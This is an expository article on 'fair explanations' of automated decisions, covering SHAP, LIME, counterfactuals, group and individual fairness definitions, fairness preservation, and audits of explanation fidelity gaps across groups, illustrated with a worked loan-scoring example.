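# Fair Explanations: Requiring That Explanations of Automated Decisions Be Accurate, Transparent and Fair

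## What is a fair explanation?

Banks, insurers, hospitals and employers use machine-learning models to help them make decisions about people. These models learn from past cases how to turn facts about a person into a score or a yes-or-no decision, and often nobody can follow the calculation by reading it. The decision therefore often comes with an explanation. For example, when a bank's model turns down a woman's loan application, the bank might write to her that the reasons were her low income and high debts.

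Most research on fairness in machine learning has examined the decisions themselves, such as whether a model turns down women more often than men. Since about 2022, a smaller body of work has examined the explanations people receive for those decisions. The reasons given may be wrong more often for women than for men, or differ between a man and a woman with the same finances. An explanation may also suggest a remedy that is far harder for one group than another, or make sense only to readers with a certain education. Researchers have called explanations "fair" for avoiding each of these faults, but a given study usually considers only one.

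### Kinds of explanation

Most of the explanations discussed here are post hoc, meaning that a separate method, called the explainer, produces them after the model is trained.

One common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature (each fact about the applicant that the model takes in) a number for its contribution to the decision. The best-known such explainer is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, which is the best guess without any information about the applicant. It then divides the difference between that average and the applicant's score among the features.

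A score with two features shows how this works. Suppose the bank computes 2 × income − 3 × debt, both in thousands of pounds, and lends at 54 points or more. The average applicant earns 40 and owes 10, so the average score is 50. The woman earns 30 and owes 12, which gives her 24 points. When a model is linear, as this one is, and its features are independent of one another, each contribution is the weight times the distance from the average:

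$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$$

Her income therefore contributes 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 points and her debt −3 × (12 − 10) = −6. These add up to −26, the full drop from 50 to 24. Income lowered her score more than debt did, so the bank can truthfully list it first in its letter.

In a more complicated model, the effect of one feature depends on which others are already known, so SHAP averages over every order in which the features could be added. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only one division meets three conditions: the contributions must sum to the score, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more. The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players, which is why descriptions of SHAP often use the word "fair". *Generating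 Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019), for example, describes the difference from the average as "fairly distributed" among the features. Fairness between features such as income and debt has no bearing on whether men and women get equally good explanations.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, takes another route. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's case, collects the model's prediction for each, gives more weight to the copies that lie closest to the real case, and fits a simple model to the results. In symbols, it picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

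$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the real model $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the applicant, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The result is a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one for a single case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the real model bends sharply even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find.

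A global surrogate approximates the model across all cases. The bank could train a short decision tree on its model's past decisions (not on who repaid) and present the tree as an explanation of how it lends.

A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have had to be different for the decision to change, without describing the inside of the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. That income would also have secured the woman's loan at the imaginary bank, by giving her 2 × 45 − 3 × 12 = 54 points. With her actual income but debts of £2,000 instead of £12,000, she would also have scored 54 points. Both explanations are true, so the explainer has to choose which to give.

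Wachter and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest change, after dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread. If this spread is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, a £15,000 rise in income counts as 1.5 and a £10,000 cut in debt as 2.5, so the letter would mention income. They add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, because a person may be unable to make it, and that giving several different counterfactuals may be better. The actions a person could take to get a better decision are called recourse.

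All of these explanations can be wrong about the model. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures a surrogate's fidelity by counting how often it agrees with the model. A surrogate that reaches the model's decision for 90 applicants in 100 has a fidelity of 90%. A feature attribution makes no decision of its own, so *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) perturbs the features to which the explanation gives little weight and measures how much the model's prediction changes. A large change means the explanation gave too little weight to something the model relies on. Fidelity measures only how well the explanation matches the model, so an explanation of an inaccurate or prejudiced model can have perfect fidelity.

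### Fair decisions

The vocabulary of fairness comes from work on decisions, and four definitions from that work matter most here. In the formulas, $A$ is a protected attribute, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not depend. $Y = 1$ means that the person would repay the loan, and $\hat{Y} = 1$ means that the model grants it.

Demographic parity requires that the model approve the same proportion of each group:

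$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, makes the same comparison only among people who would repay:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

A model can satisfy equal opportunity without satisfying demographic parity. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan. A model that lends to exactly those people satisfies equal opportunity, but its demographic parity gap, the difference between the groups' approval rates, is 20 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues consider this a flaw in demographic parity. They also object that a bank could satisfy parity by lending to creditworthy men and to women who cannot repay, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group.

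Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that similar individuals receive similar treatment, with similarity defined by a measure suited to the task. Formally, the difference between two people's outcomes may be at most a fixed multiple $L$ of the distance between the people: $d_Y(f(x), f(x')) \le L \cdot d_X(x, x')$. What this requires in practice depends almost entirely on how $d_X$ is defined. For example, two applicants with equal incomes and different postcodes count as alike only if whoever defines $d_X$ has decided that postcodes do not matter.

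Counterfactual fairness asks about one person in two worlds. According to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

$$\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow 0}(U) \sim \hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow 1}(U)$$

The two sides are the model's predictions for the same person with the group set to each of two values. The sign between them means that each prediction is equally likely on both sides, given everything on record about the person. $U$ stands for background factors that stay fixed, while everything that group membership causes changes with it. Their example is an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, they pay more for no good reason. Deleting race from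 the data does not help, because the colour of the car is a proxy for race.

A counterfactual explanation is different from counterfactual fairness. The explanation describes how facts about a person, such as income, would have to differ for the decision to change. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Wachter and colleagues also draw this contrast. Testing for counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how group membership affects a person's other features, which a counterfactual explanation does not need. A bank could send every rejected applicant a correct counterfactual explanation even if its model badly failed the fairness test.

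### The three-part definition

*On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, February 2024) defines fair explanations as ones that are "accurate and transparent but also align with fairness criteria". This definition is convenient but thin. The paper is a survey of the use of explanations to study unfair models, and the definition appears in a note at the end of its background section on fairness. The note relies on three earlier papers: the two 2022 papers by Dai and colleagues and by Balagopalan and colleagues, and *Fairness and Explainability* (Zhao, Wang and Derr, 2023).

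Balagopalan and colleagues had already outlined the definition. They list three goals that most post hoc methods pursue (reliability, robustness and simplicity) and promote a fourth, fairness, by which they mean that the quality of an explanation should not depend on group membership. In the 2024 version, "accurate" most naturally means fidelity. Fragkathoulas and colleagues do not define "transparent", though one of the quality measures they mention is sparsity, which they describe as clarity and ease of interpretation for users.

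The third condition is the hard one because "fairness criteria" could refer to any of the definitions above, and none of them applies to explanations without changes. Demographic parity, for example, compares how often different groups get a loan, but everyone who gets a letter gets some sort of explanation. Someone must first decide which property of the explanations should be equal. Fragkathoulas and colleagues illustrate the condition with Dai and colleagues' comparison of average quality between groups and mention diversity as a further measure of quality for recommendations, but go no further. The wider literature contains four answers to the question of what should be equal.

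### Four readings of the third condition

The three papers behind the definition all call for explanations of equal quality across groups. Suppose the bank replaces its two-feature score with a complex model and explains refusals with a surrogate. Of 100 men and 100 women whom the model refused, the surrogate also refuses 95 of the men but only 75 of the women. It would have granted loans to the other 25 women, so any reason it gives for refusing them cannot be the model's reason. The overall fidelity of 85% does not show this difference. Audits from 2022 found such gaps in real data, though mostly smaller ones. Balagopalan and colleagues ask for *equally high* fidelity. Equal fidelity alone would not be enough, since the bank could achieve it by giving men worse reasons.

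Zhao and colleagues apply demographic parity to explanations almost literally, treating a high-quality explanation as the good outcome and asking whether the same proportion of each group receives one. Researchers must also choose how to define quality. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) scores explanations of text classifiers by their agreement with the words people marked as reasons, and measures disparity as the largest difference between any two groups' average scores. This agreement is different from fidelity, because an explanation can name the reasons a sensible person would give and still completely misreport how the model made its decision.

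Other researchers focus on the content of explanations rather than their quality, and ask that similar people get the same explanation. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe the loan case in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* Two applicants from different groups have nearly identical finances, and the model approves both, but its decision depends on credit score and income for one and on employment history and collateral for the other. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this difference. Their survey of the field, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), generalizes the idea to a condition called conditional invariance, which requires that people alike in all task-relevant features receive the same distribution of explanations regardless of their group.

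A stricter variant, Equal Treatment, drops the words "alike in all task-relevant features". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines it as requiring that explanations be statistically independent of the group. The bank's two-feature score treats like people alike, since a man and a woman with the same income and debt always get the same two contributions. But if men earn more on average, men as a group will have higher income contributions than women, and the score will fail Equal Treatment.

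Zhao and colleagues considered comparing the explanations themselves but decided against it. They argue that explanations differ for many reasons in real life, and that judging which differences amount to bias takes expert knowledge. Comparing the quality of explanations is more practical because it doesn't require that knowledge. But it misses cases like the two applicants above, each of whom may have received a perfectly accurate explanation.

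Equal cost is a demand about what happens after the letter arrives. Return to the bank with the two-feature score, and suppose that the women it turns down fall 30 points short on average and the men 10. Each point takes £500 of extra income. The letters then tell women, on average, to earn £15,000 more, and men £5,000 more. Every letter is exact, and like applicants get like letters, so the bank satisfies both equal quality and the demand for the same explanation. It still hands one group a much longer road to a loan. The usual measure is burden, the average distance between the members of a group and their counterfactuals:

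$$\text{Burden}(G) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} \text{distance}(x_i, x_i')$$

It is debatable whether this is a fault in the explanation. Popoola and Sheppard include equal cost among their five axioms for a fair explanation system, while Fragkathoulas and colleagues treat burden as a way to measure the unfairness of a *classifier*. The second view seems more natural in the case just given, because the letters only report a distance already fixed by the model and the applicants' finances. But when several counterfactuals are available, as with income and debt, the explainer selects which one a person receives, and it could select worse ones for one group than for another.

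On the last reading, an explanation is fair if the people who receive it are equally able to understand it. Suppose the bank sends two women with identical finances the same chart, with −20 beside income and −6 beside debt. One of them is an accountant and understands that the numbers compare her with the average applicant. The other concludes that she must earn £20,000 more, when £15,000 would do. If such mistakes are more common in one group than in another, the bank has informed the groups unequally, even though it gave everyone the same explanation. Popoola and Sheppard call this kind of fairness epistemic fairness, and include in it the ability to contest a decision and to act on the reasons for it. According to them, wording alone can make an explanation less fair in this sense. "Your credit score is insufficient" and a statement that 50 more points would change the decision may rest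 on the same numbers but lead people to respond differently.

An explanation can suit some readers better than others. Ribeiro and colleagues noted this when they introduced LIME in 2016, writing that a machine-learning practitioner may be able to interpret a small network of probabilities, where a lay person would prefer a few weighted features. It is not obvious which form suits lay people best. Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because they require no knowledge of how a model works. However, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a user study on loan decisions, found that participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones.

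Evidence about groups of readers is scarcer. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured how much written explanations from a language model helped people with charts of a model's behaviour. Self-reported trust rose by 0.418 points among the 47 participants with a master's degree or more and by 0.162 among the 81 with less education. The comparison was exploratory, education is not usually a protected attribute, and a rise in trust does not prove understanding. Popoola and Sheppard claim that no existing metric captures equal understanding. Assessing it would then require studies that show explanations to people from the groups concerned and test what they understand.

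## How does this differ from using explanations to find unfairness?

Most research that connects explanations with fairness uses explanations as evidence about the model. For example, a regulator who suspects that the bank discriminates against women might ask for the SHAP values behind a thousand decisions and check how much sex, or a proxy for it such as part-time work, contributed to the scores. She is not concerned with whether the letters were useful to the women who received them. Someone who demands fair explanations asks whether the reasons those women got were as accurate and useful as the reasons men got.

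A difference between the explanations given to two groups can help when the aim is to find unfair models, but it can be a problem when the aim is to give fair explanations. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, restated the usual group-fairness criteria in terms of explanations and proposed to detect unfair models that way. If the bank's model treats men and women differently, the regulator wants the explanations to differ, because that reveals the different treatment. A woman who compares her letter with a man's may regard that same difference as the injustice.

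Surveys have not always distinguished fair explanations from the use of explanations to find unfairness. Fragkathoulas and colleagues do so by sorting the uses of explanations into measuring unfairness, finding its causes and designing remedies, and mentioning fair explanations separately. Popoola and Sheppard criticize earlier surveys for treating the fairness of explanations as part of either fair outcomes or explanation quality, and so overlooking it as a subject of its own.

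### Four combinations

A model and its explanations can each be fair or unfair, and the audit by Balagopalan and colleagues contains a case of all four combinations. In the table below, a model is fair if its demographic parity gap is small, and its explanations are fair if their fidelity is about the same for both groups. The audit measured fidelity by agreement between surrogate and model, and also by AUROC, the chance that the surrogate ranks a random person the model flags above a random person the model does not flag. All gaps are in percentage points.

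| Model | Explanations | What the model predicts, and the groups | Model and surrogate | Parity gap | Agreement gap | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Fair | Death in intensive care, by sex | Logistic regression, additive model | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Fair | Unfair | Death in intensive care, by sex | Logistic regression, decision tree | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| Unfair | Fair | Reoffending, by race | Logistic regression, additive model | 22.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
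| Unfair | Unfair | Income above $50,000, by sex | Neural network, LIME | 16.1 | 20.6 | 3.0 |

The two intensive-care rows cover the same type of model trained on the same data, and differ only in the surrogate used to explain it. An additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, imitates the original model almost equally well for men and women, but a small decision tree does not. A hospital could therefore have a fair model and still give one sex worse explanations because it chose the wrong surrogate.

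That case does depend on the measure. The tree's gap is only 1.2 points when measured by agreement with the model. But the model predicts survival for about 96% of patients, so a tree can agree with it most of the time by predicting survival for nearly everyone. AUROC also reflects how well the tree identifies the few patients the model flags.

In the reoffending case, the model flags a much larger share of one racial group than of the other. The surrogate matches the model's behaviour almost perfectly for both groups, so everyone gets an equally accurate explanation of a model that many people would call unfair. This is probably the most useful kind of explanation for somebody who wants to challenge the model, and it shows that a fair explanation does not imply a fair decision.

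Making decisions fairer does not necessarily make their explanations fairer. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* reports that removing bias from a hate-speech classifier's predictions was not enough to remove the gaps in its explanations. It concludes that the two kinds of fairness are "related but distinct objectives".

### Fairness preservation

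The two purposes overlap when somebody judges the model by its explanation. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* that this is often the only option. Calculating the demographic parity gap directly requires the bank's decisions and the applicants' sexes. A customer, a journalist or a loan officer may have neither, and then has to rely on the explanation.

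Dai and colleagues therefore propose that an explanation should not raise a false alarm about a fair model, nor make an unfair model look innocuous. For a measure of group fairness $\mathcal{M}$, such as the demographic parity gap, a surrogate $g$ preserves the fairness of the model $f$ if

$$|\mathcal{M}(f) - \mathcal{M}(g)| \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. In other words, replacing the model with the surrogate should give nearly the same reading on the fairness measure. The condition does not require a fair model. A surrogate of a badly unfair model satisfies it by being just as unfair.

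They also sketch a version for individuals. When only a person's group is changed, the explanation should change to match any change in the model's output, and otherwise stay the same.

The paper's main example shows how an explainer can fail without anybody trying to deceive. A model approves people in one group when a certain feature exceeds 5 and people in the other when it exceeds 6. Such separate thresholds can result from an attempt to make a model fairer. A surrogate that uses one threshold for everyone will put it at about 5.5 if the groups are equally large, which is wrong for both. In the paper's test, the group with the higher threshold made up only 27% of the population, and LIME put the single threshold close to 5, so its explanation was nearly correct for the majority but wrong for the minority. The same error also kept anyone reading the explanation from seeing that the model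 had two thresholds.

As a remedy, they added a third penalty to the quantity that LIME minimises, which already includes penalties for poor imitation and complexity. The new penalty is the absolute difference between the surrogate's demographic parity gap and the model's, multiplied by an adjustable weight. They tried this on records from COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and called the results promising, though they offered the method more as a provocation than as a finished proposal.

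LIME fits a new surrogate for every person, so there is no single surrogate whose approval rates anyone could compare. Dai and colleagues instead compare the rates among the altered copies that LIME makes of each case. Because those copies are invented people, a surrogate could preserve the gap among them and still misrepresent it among the bank's real applicants. The copies also have no repayment history, which rules out criteria such as equal opportunity that depend on who would repay.

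### Why equal fidelity is not enough

A surrogate can have equally high fidelity for both groups and still fail to preserve fairness. Balagopalan and colleagues proved a theorem that shows what preserving fairness requires.

Let $f(x_i)$ be 1 if the model approves person $i$ and 0 if it refuses, and let $g(x_i)$ be the same for the surrogate. The surrogate's signed error is $e_i = g(x_i) - f(x_i)$. It is 0 when the two agree, −1 when the surrogate refuses someone the model approved, and +1 when it approves someone the model refused. Since $g(x_i) = f(x_i) + e_i$ for every person, the averages within groups A and B (marked with bars) obey the same rule:

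$$\bar{g}_A = \bar{f}_A + \bar{e}_A, \qquad \bar{g}_B = \bar{f}_B + \bar{e}_B$$

These averages of $f$ and $g$ are approval rates. Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

$$(\bar{g}_A - \bar{g}_B) - (\bar{f}_A - \bar{f}_B) = \bar{e}_A - \bar{e}_B$$

The left side is the surrogate's demographic parity gap minus the model's, and the right side is the difference between the groups' mean signed errors. Balagopalan and colleagues state the result for surrogates trained to imitate the model closely, but the algebra holds for any surrogate. For equal opportunity, the same argument works if the averages include only people who would repay.

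Fidelity counts the surrogate's errors but ignores their direction, which the theorem depends on. Suppose the bank's model approves 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, a gap of 0.20. The surrogate disagrees with the model on 10 people in each group. In A, it turns 10 approvals into refusals, so the mean signed error is −0.10. In B, it turns 10 refusals into approvals, so the mean is +0.10. The difference between these means is −0.20, which cancels the model's gap. The surrogate therefore approves 50 people in each group and looks fair, although its fidelity is 90% for both.

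Other patterns of error give different results:

| Surrogate's errors | Fidelity in A and B | Approvals in A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 100% | 60, 40 | 20 |
| 10 approvals become refusals in A, 10 refusals become approvals in B | 90%, 90% | 50, 50 | 0 |
| 10 refusals become approvals in A, 10 approvals become refusals in B | 90%, 90% | 70, 30 | 40 |
| 10 approvals become refusals in each group | 90%, 90% | 50, 30 | 20 |
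| 5 errors in each direction in A, none in B | 90%, 100% | 60, 40 | 20 |

The third row is a false alarm, because the surrogate shows a gap twice as large as the real one. In the last row, the surrogate is less faithful to group A but still reproduces the gap correctly. So neither equal fidelity nor fairness preservation ensures the other.

The audit found something close to the last row. LIME agreed with the income model 20.6 points less often for one sex than for the other, but the mean signed errors for the two sexes differed by only 0.8 points. By the theorem, the surrogates gave almost the right difference between men's and women's average scores. They would have been much more useful to a regulator who wanted to know that difference than to individuals in the group with lower agreement.

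High fidelity does limit how far a surrogate can misstate the gap between groups. A group's mean signed error can't be larger in size than the share of its members on whom the surrogate and the model disagree, so the surrogate can misstate the gap by at most the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. With 90% fidelity in both groups, the limit is 20 percentage points, enough to hide the bank's whole gap. With 99%, it is 2 points. Anyone using a surrogate to judge a model's fairness should ask for the mean signed errors as well as the fidelity, particularly because a company could deliberately search for a surrogate that makes its model look fairer.

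### What explanations can do for fairness

Researchers have credited explanations with much more than preserving one fairness measure. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) examined these claims in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. They searched the literature in September 2022, followed citations from 122 articles, and ended with 175. They identified seven typical claims in these articles and attached caveats to each.

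| Claim: explanations... | Main caveats |
|---|---|
| help to achieve fairness in general | Ideas of fairness conflict, and people can understand a model completely and still find it unfair. |
| let people report whether a model meets a formal criterion | A low weight on race or sex does not guarantee equal outcomes, and developers can manipulate explanations. |
| let people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about which people are alike and what causes what. |
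| let people reduce unfairness | Removing information about groups can make a model less fair. |
| inform people's judgement of fairness | Explanations can mislead, and companies have reason to choose the least revealing one. |
| make people see decisions as fairer | People tend to call decisions fair when they like the outcome, and an unfair system ought not to look fair. |
| let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common explainers give poor clues about unfair outcomes, and people often trust a model too much or too little. |

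The caveat about low weights matters most for the regulator. The bank's two-feature score does not use sex, so sex contributes nothing to any decision. But if men earn more on average, more men will reach the 54 points needed for a loan. If the bank then lowers the pass mark for women until the approval rates are equal, the demographic parity gap disappears, but sex now affects many decisions. A regulator who looked only at the contribution of sex would clear the bank when its approval rates were unequal and suspect it when they were equal. Deck and colleagues name Jain and colleagues among those who take a low weight to guarantee demographic parity.

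For people who object to any use of sex in lending, whatever the approval rates, the contribution of sex is still the right thing to check. It is a mistake to treat it as an answer to a different question, such as whether men and women are approved at the same rate.

The caveat about removing group information has a similar basis. A college applicant whose family can pay for coaching and repeat attempts tends to score higher on an admissions test than an equally able applicant without that money. The same score may then predict different things in different groups. A model that has to ignore the group will mostly follow the majority's pattern.

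Deck and colleagues find three recurring faults in the claims. Many are vague, many give no reason why using a protected attribute is unfair, and some attribute abilities to explainers that they lack, such as producing equal outcomes with a tool that only lists influential features. They recommend that anyone who makes such a claim name the explanation method, the fairness goal, how the method is supposed to serve that goal, and who benefits. This is good advice, and it would have prevented much of the confusion between the regulator's purpose and the applicant's. However, their evidence consists of what articles assert, so it cannot show how often explanations help in practice.

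They mention fair explanations only briefly. Under the claim about sources of unfairness, they note that a few articles had begun to treat unequal explanation quality as a form of unfairness in itself.

### Matching explanations to goals

Several of the same researchers then tried to fill in the missing details in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024). The paper lists eight fairness goals and matches each goal to the stages at which it matters when building and using a system.

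- **Fairness understanding**: when developers define the problem, a description of existing differences between groups can help them decide what fairness should mean.
- **Data fairness**: summaries of the training data can reveal missing groups, wrong labels and traces of past discrimination.
- **Formal fairness**: during testing, outcome statistics and feature attributions can help developers look for violations of criteria such as demographic parity.
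- **Perceived fairness**: explanations can help people form an opinion of the system, ideally a favourable one only if the system deserves it.
- **Fairness with human oversight**: staff may use explanations to decide when to overrule the model.
- **Empowering fairness**: counterfactual explanations can help people contest a decision or obtain a better one.
- **Long-term fairness**: monitoring can show whether a system becomes less fair after its release.
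- **Informational fairness**: the people responsible should give truthful, understandable and relevant information about all of the above.

The last goal differs from the others because it treats the explanation itself as something people are owed. It comes closest to the demand for fair explanations, but its definition does not mention equality between groups. A related worry under long-term fairness is that a counterfactual explanation revealing the exact threshold for a loan lets applicants adjust their behaviour to it, and some clients may get that information while others don't.

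The mapping uses "explanation" very broadly, to include outcome statistics and documents describing a dataset, which makes it easier to argue that explanations promote fairness. In the COMPAS case, for example, the developer, Northpointe, had tested for predictive parity, meaning that people labelled high-risk in each group reoffend equally often. Journalists at ProPublica checked equalized odds, which requires equal rates of true and false positives across groups, and found that COMPAS failed. They needed tables of outcomes to do this, but not an account of how the model worked.

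### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) quantified some of these claims using classifiers that label online comments as toxic or not. To measure unfairness directly, they replaced the words in a comment that identify a group, for example changing "black" to "white", and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then tested whether 16 variants of feature attribution gave those words more weight when the prediction changed more.

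The better variants could detect biased predictions. The best were those that delete a word and measure how the output changes, and some that measure how strongly the output reacts to a word, regardless of direction. A variant's faithfulness to the model did not determine how well it detected bias, so the best tool for a regulator may not be the one that gives applicants the most accurate reasons.

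Explanations did less well at picking the fairest of several models. None of the variants consistently matched simply swapping the group words in a validation set, which ranked the generative language models perfectly and often took less computation. Wang and colleagues suspect that training a model to be less biased also alters its explanations, which makes weights hard to compare across models. They advise against using explanations to choose between models. During training, however, penalising the weight on group words reduced several kinds of bias with little or no loss of accuracy.

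They also asked language models to judge whether predictions relied on bias. A small model, Qwen3-4B, flagged only 86 of 4,000 predictions, and those were less unfair on average than the rest. A larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399 and did better, but still much worse than a rule that flagged the half of predictions with the highest weight on group words.

These results support a modest version of the optimistic view. Explanations can point an auditor to individual decisions worth checking, but someone who can run the swap test learns more from it about the model as a whole. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) also sees the main benefit in single cases. It uses abductive explanations, which identify a set of facts about a person that is enough to account for the decision. If those facts include a postcode, an auditor can ask whether it is a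 proxy for race, even if approval rates look equal. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* is more cautious. It accepts explanations as one way to hold systems accountable, but warns that developers may have to reshape a problem to suit the available explainers, losing information and accuracy.

Other recent work treats differences between explanations as a measure of the model's own fairness. In *MESD* (2026), Popoola and Sheppard present a metric that compares the quality of explanations across subgroups, such as Black women or white men, and gives extra weight to the worst-off. They count a disparity as a failure of procedural fairness, which is the fairness of how a decision is reached.

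This makes the regulator's purpose and the applicant's very similar, and makes it harder to tell whether the model or the explainer is at fault. Suppose that a man and a woman with the same finances get different explanations. If the explainer has correctly reported that the model used different reasons, the bank needs a new model, but if the model treated them alike, the bank needs a new explainer. We cannot tell which is true from the metric alone. Popoola and Sheppard themselves argue in their survey that no post hoc method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

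## Do some groups get less accurate explanations than others?

In 2022, two research teams looked in real data for gaps like the one at the imaginary bank, where a surrogate matched the model less often for refused women than for refused men. Balagopalan and colleagues focused on fidelity, while Dai and colleagues compared several aspects of explanation quality. Some of the gaps they found are large and probably real, but others are about the size that chance would produce. Whether a gap appears at all can also depend on how a researcher defines accuracy.

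Dai and colleagues give a medical example of why this could matter. Suppose that a diagnostic model is equally bad for both sexes and relies on irrelevant facts, such as the name of the hospital. Doctors can see this from the explanations for male patients, so they ignore the model and use their own judgement. But the explanations for female patients wrongly list fever and heart rate instead, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women.

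### Scoring a single explanation

The 2022 audit by Dai and colleagues uses five measures, each of which scores one explanation for one person $x$. In the formulas, $\phi(x)$ lists the contribution the explainer assigns to each of that person's features.

Ground-truth fidelity works only for models with a readable weight for each feature, like the bank's two-feature score. It is the share of the explanation's $k$ most important features that also have the $k$ largest weights $w$ in the model:

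$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(\phi(x)) \cap \text{top}_k(w)|}{k}$$

Most complex models have no such weights. For them, the audit uses a perturbation test called prediction-gap fidelity. The auditor leaves the $k$ top-ranked features alone, adds a little random noise to all the others to make an altered copy $\tilde{x}$, and records how far the predicted probability $h$ moves on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|h(x) - h(\tilde{x})|\,\big]$$

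Despite the name, a higher number is worse, because it means the explanation missed something important. Dai and colleagues set $k$ to 5 and averaged over 1,000 altered copies.

Ground-truth fidelity and prediction-gap fidelity can both give a low score to a truthful explanation. The woman at the imaginary bank lost 20 points because of her income and 6 because of her debts, so SHAP ranks income first. But the weight on debt is 3 and the weight on income is 2, so with $k = 1$ the ground-truth fidelity of her explanation is zero. Prediction-gap fidelity is also higher for an explanation that names debt, because a small change in debt moves the score more than an equal change in income. Both rankings are correct, because the weights describe how sensitive the score is to each feature, while SHAP describes how much her own income and debts lowered her score compared with the average applicant's.

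Instability is the amount by which an explanation changes when the person changes slightly. The auditor adds a little noise $z$ to every feature and sums the absolute changes in the contributions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x + z)\|_1\,\big]$$

Under the bank's linear score, £1,000 of extra income changes the income contribution by 2 points for every applicant, so instability is the same for all groups. In a nonlinear model, instability can be higher for some applicants than for others, and those applicants may come disproportionately from one group.

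Inconsistency is the variation between repeated explanations of exactly the same case. Explainers such as LIME rely on random samples, so a second run can give a different answer. If $\phi_0$ is the first run and $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m$ are the later ones, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \|\phi_0(x) - \phi_j(x)\|_1$$

A doctor might request an explanation three times and use it only if the answers agree. She would then rely on explanations more often for the group whose explanations are more consistent.

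Complexity counts the features whose contribution exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\phi_i(x) > t]$$

Read literally, this formula ignores negative contributions, so the woman's explanation of −20 and −6 would have a complexity of zero. Counting contributions by absolute size gives 2, which seems closer to the purpose of estimating how much a reader has to take in.

Dai and colleagues point out that explanations can be more complex for one group than for another without being faulty. Suppose a model judges men on income alone and women on income, debts and length of employment. An accurate explanation will then list one reason for a man and three for a woman. The bank could make the explanations equally short only by leaving out two of the woman's real reasons. Even a model that uses one formula for everybody can produce such a gap. An applicant whose income is exactly average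 gets a SHAP contribution of zero for it, so a group in which many people have average incomes will get simpler explanations. The longer explanations may still be harder for the people who receive them to read, but that difficulty comes from reporting the model correctly.

### From individual scores to group gaps

To compare groups, Dai and colleagues average each measure within each group and test whether the averages differ. Balagopalan and colleagues instead define two gaps. They score surrogates by $L(f(x_i), g(x_i))$, which in the simplest case is 1 when the surrogate $g$ agrees with the model $f$ about person $i$ and 0 when it does not. Let $F$ be the average of these scores over everybody and $F_j$ the average within group $j$. The maximum fidelity gap from average is

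$$\Delta = \max_j \,(F - F_j)$$

and the mean fidelity gap among subgroups, for $G$ groups, is

$$\Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)} \sum_{k<j} |F_k - F_j|$$

The gap from average measures how far the overall figure overstates explanation quality for the worst-served group. The gap between groups is the average difference over all pairs of groups. At the imaginary bank, fidelity was 95% for 100 men, 75% for 100 women and 85% overall, so the gap from average is 10 points and the gap between groups is 20 points.

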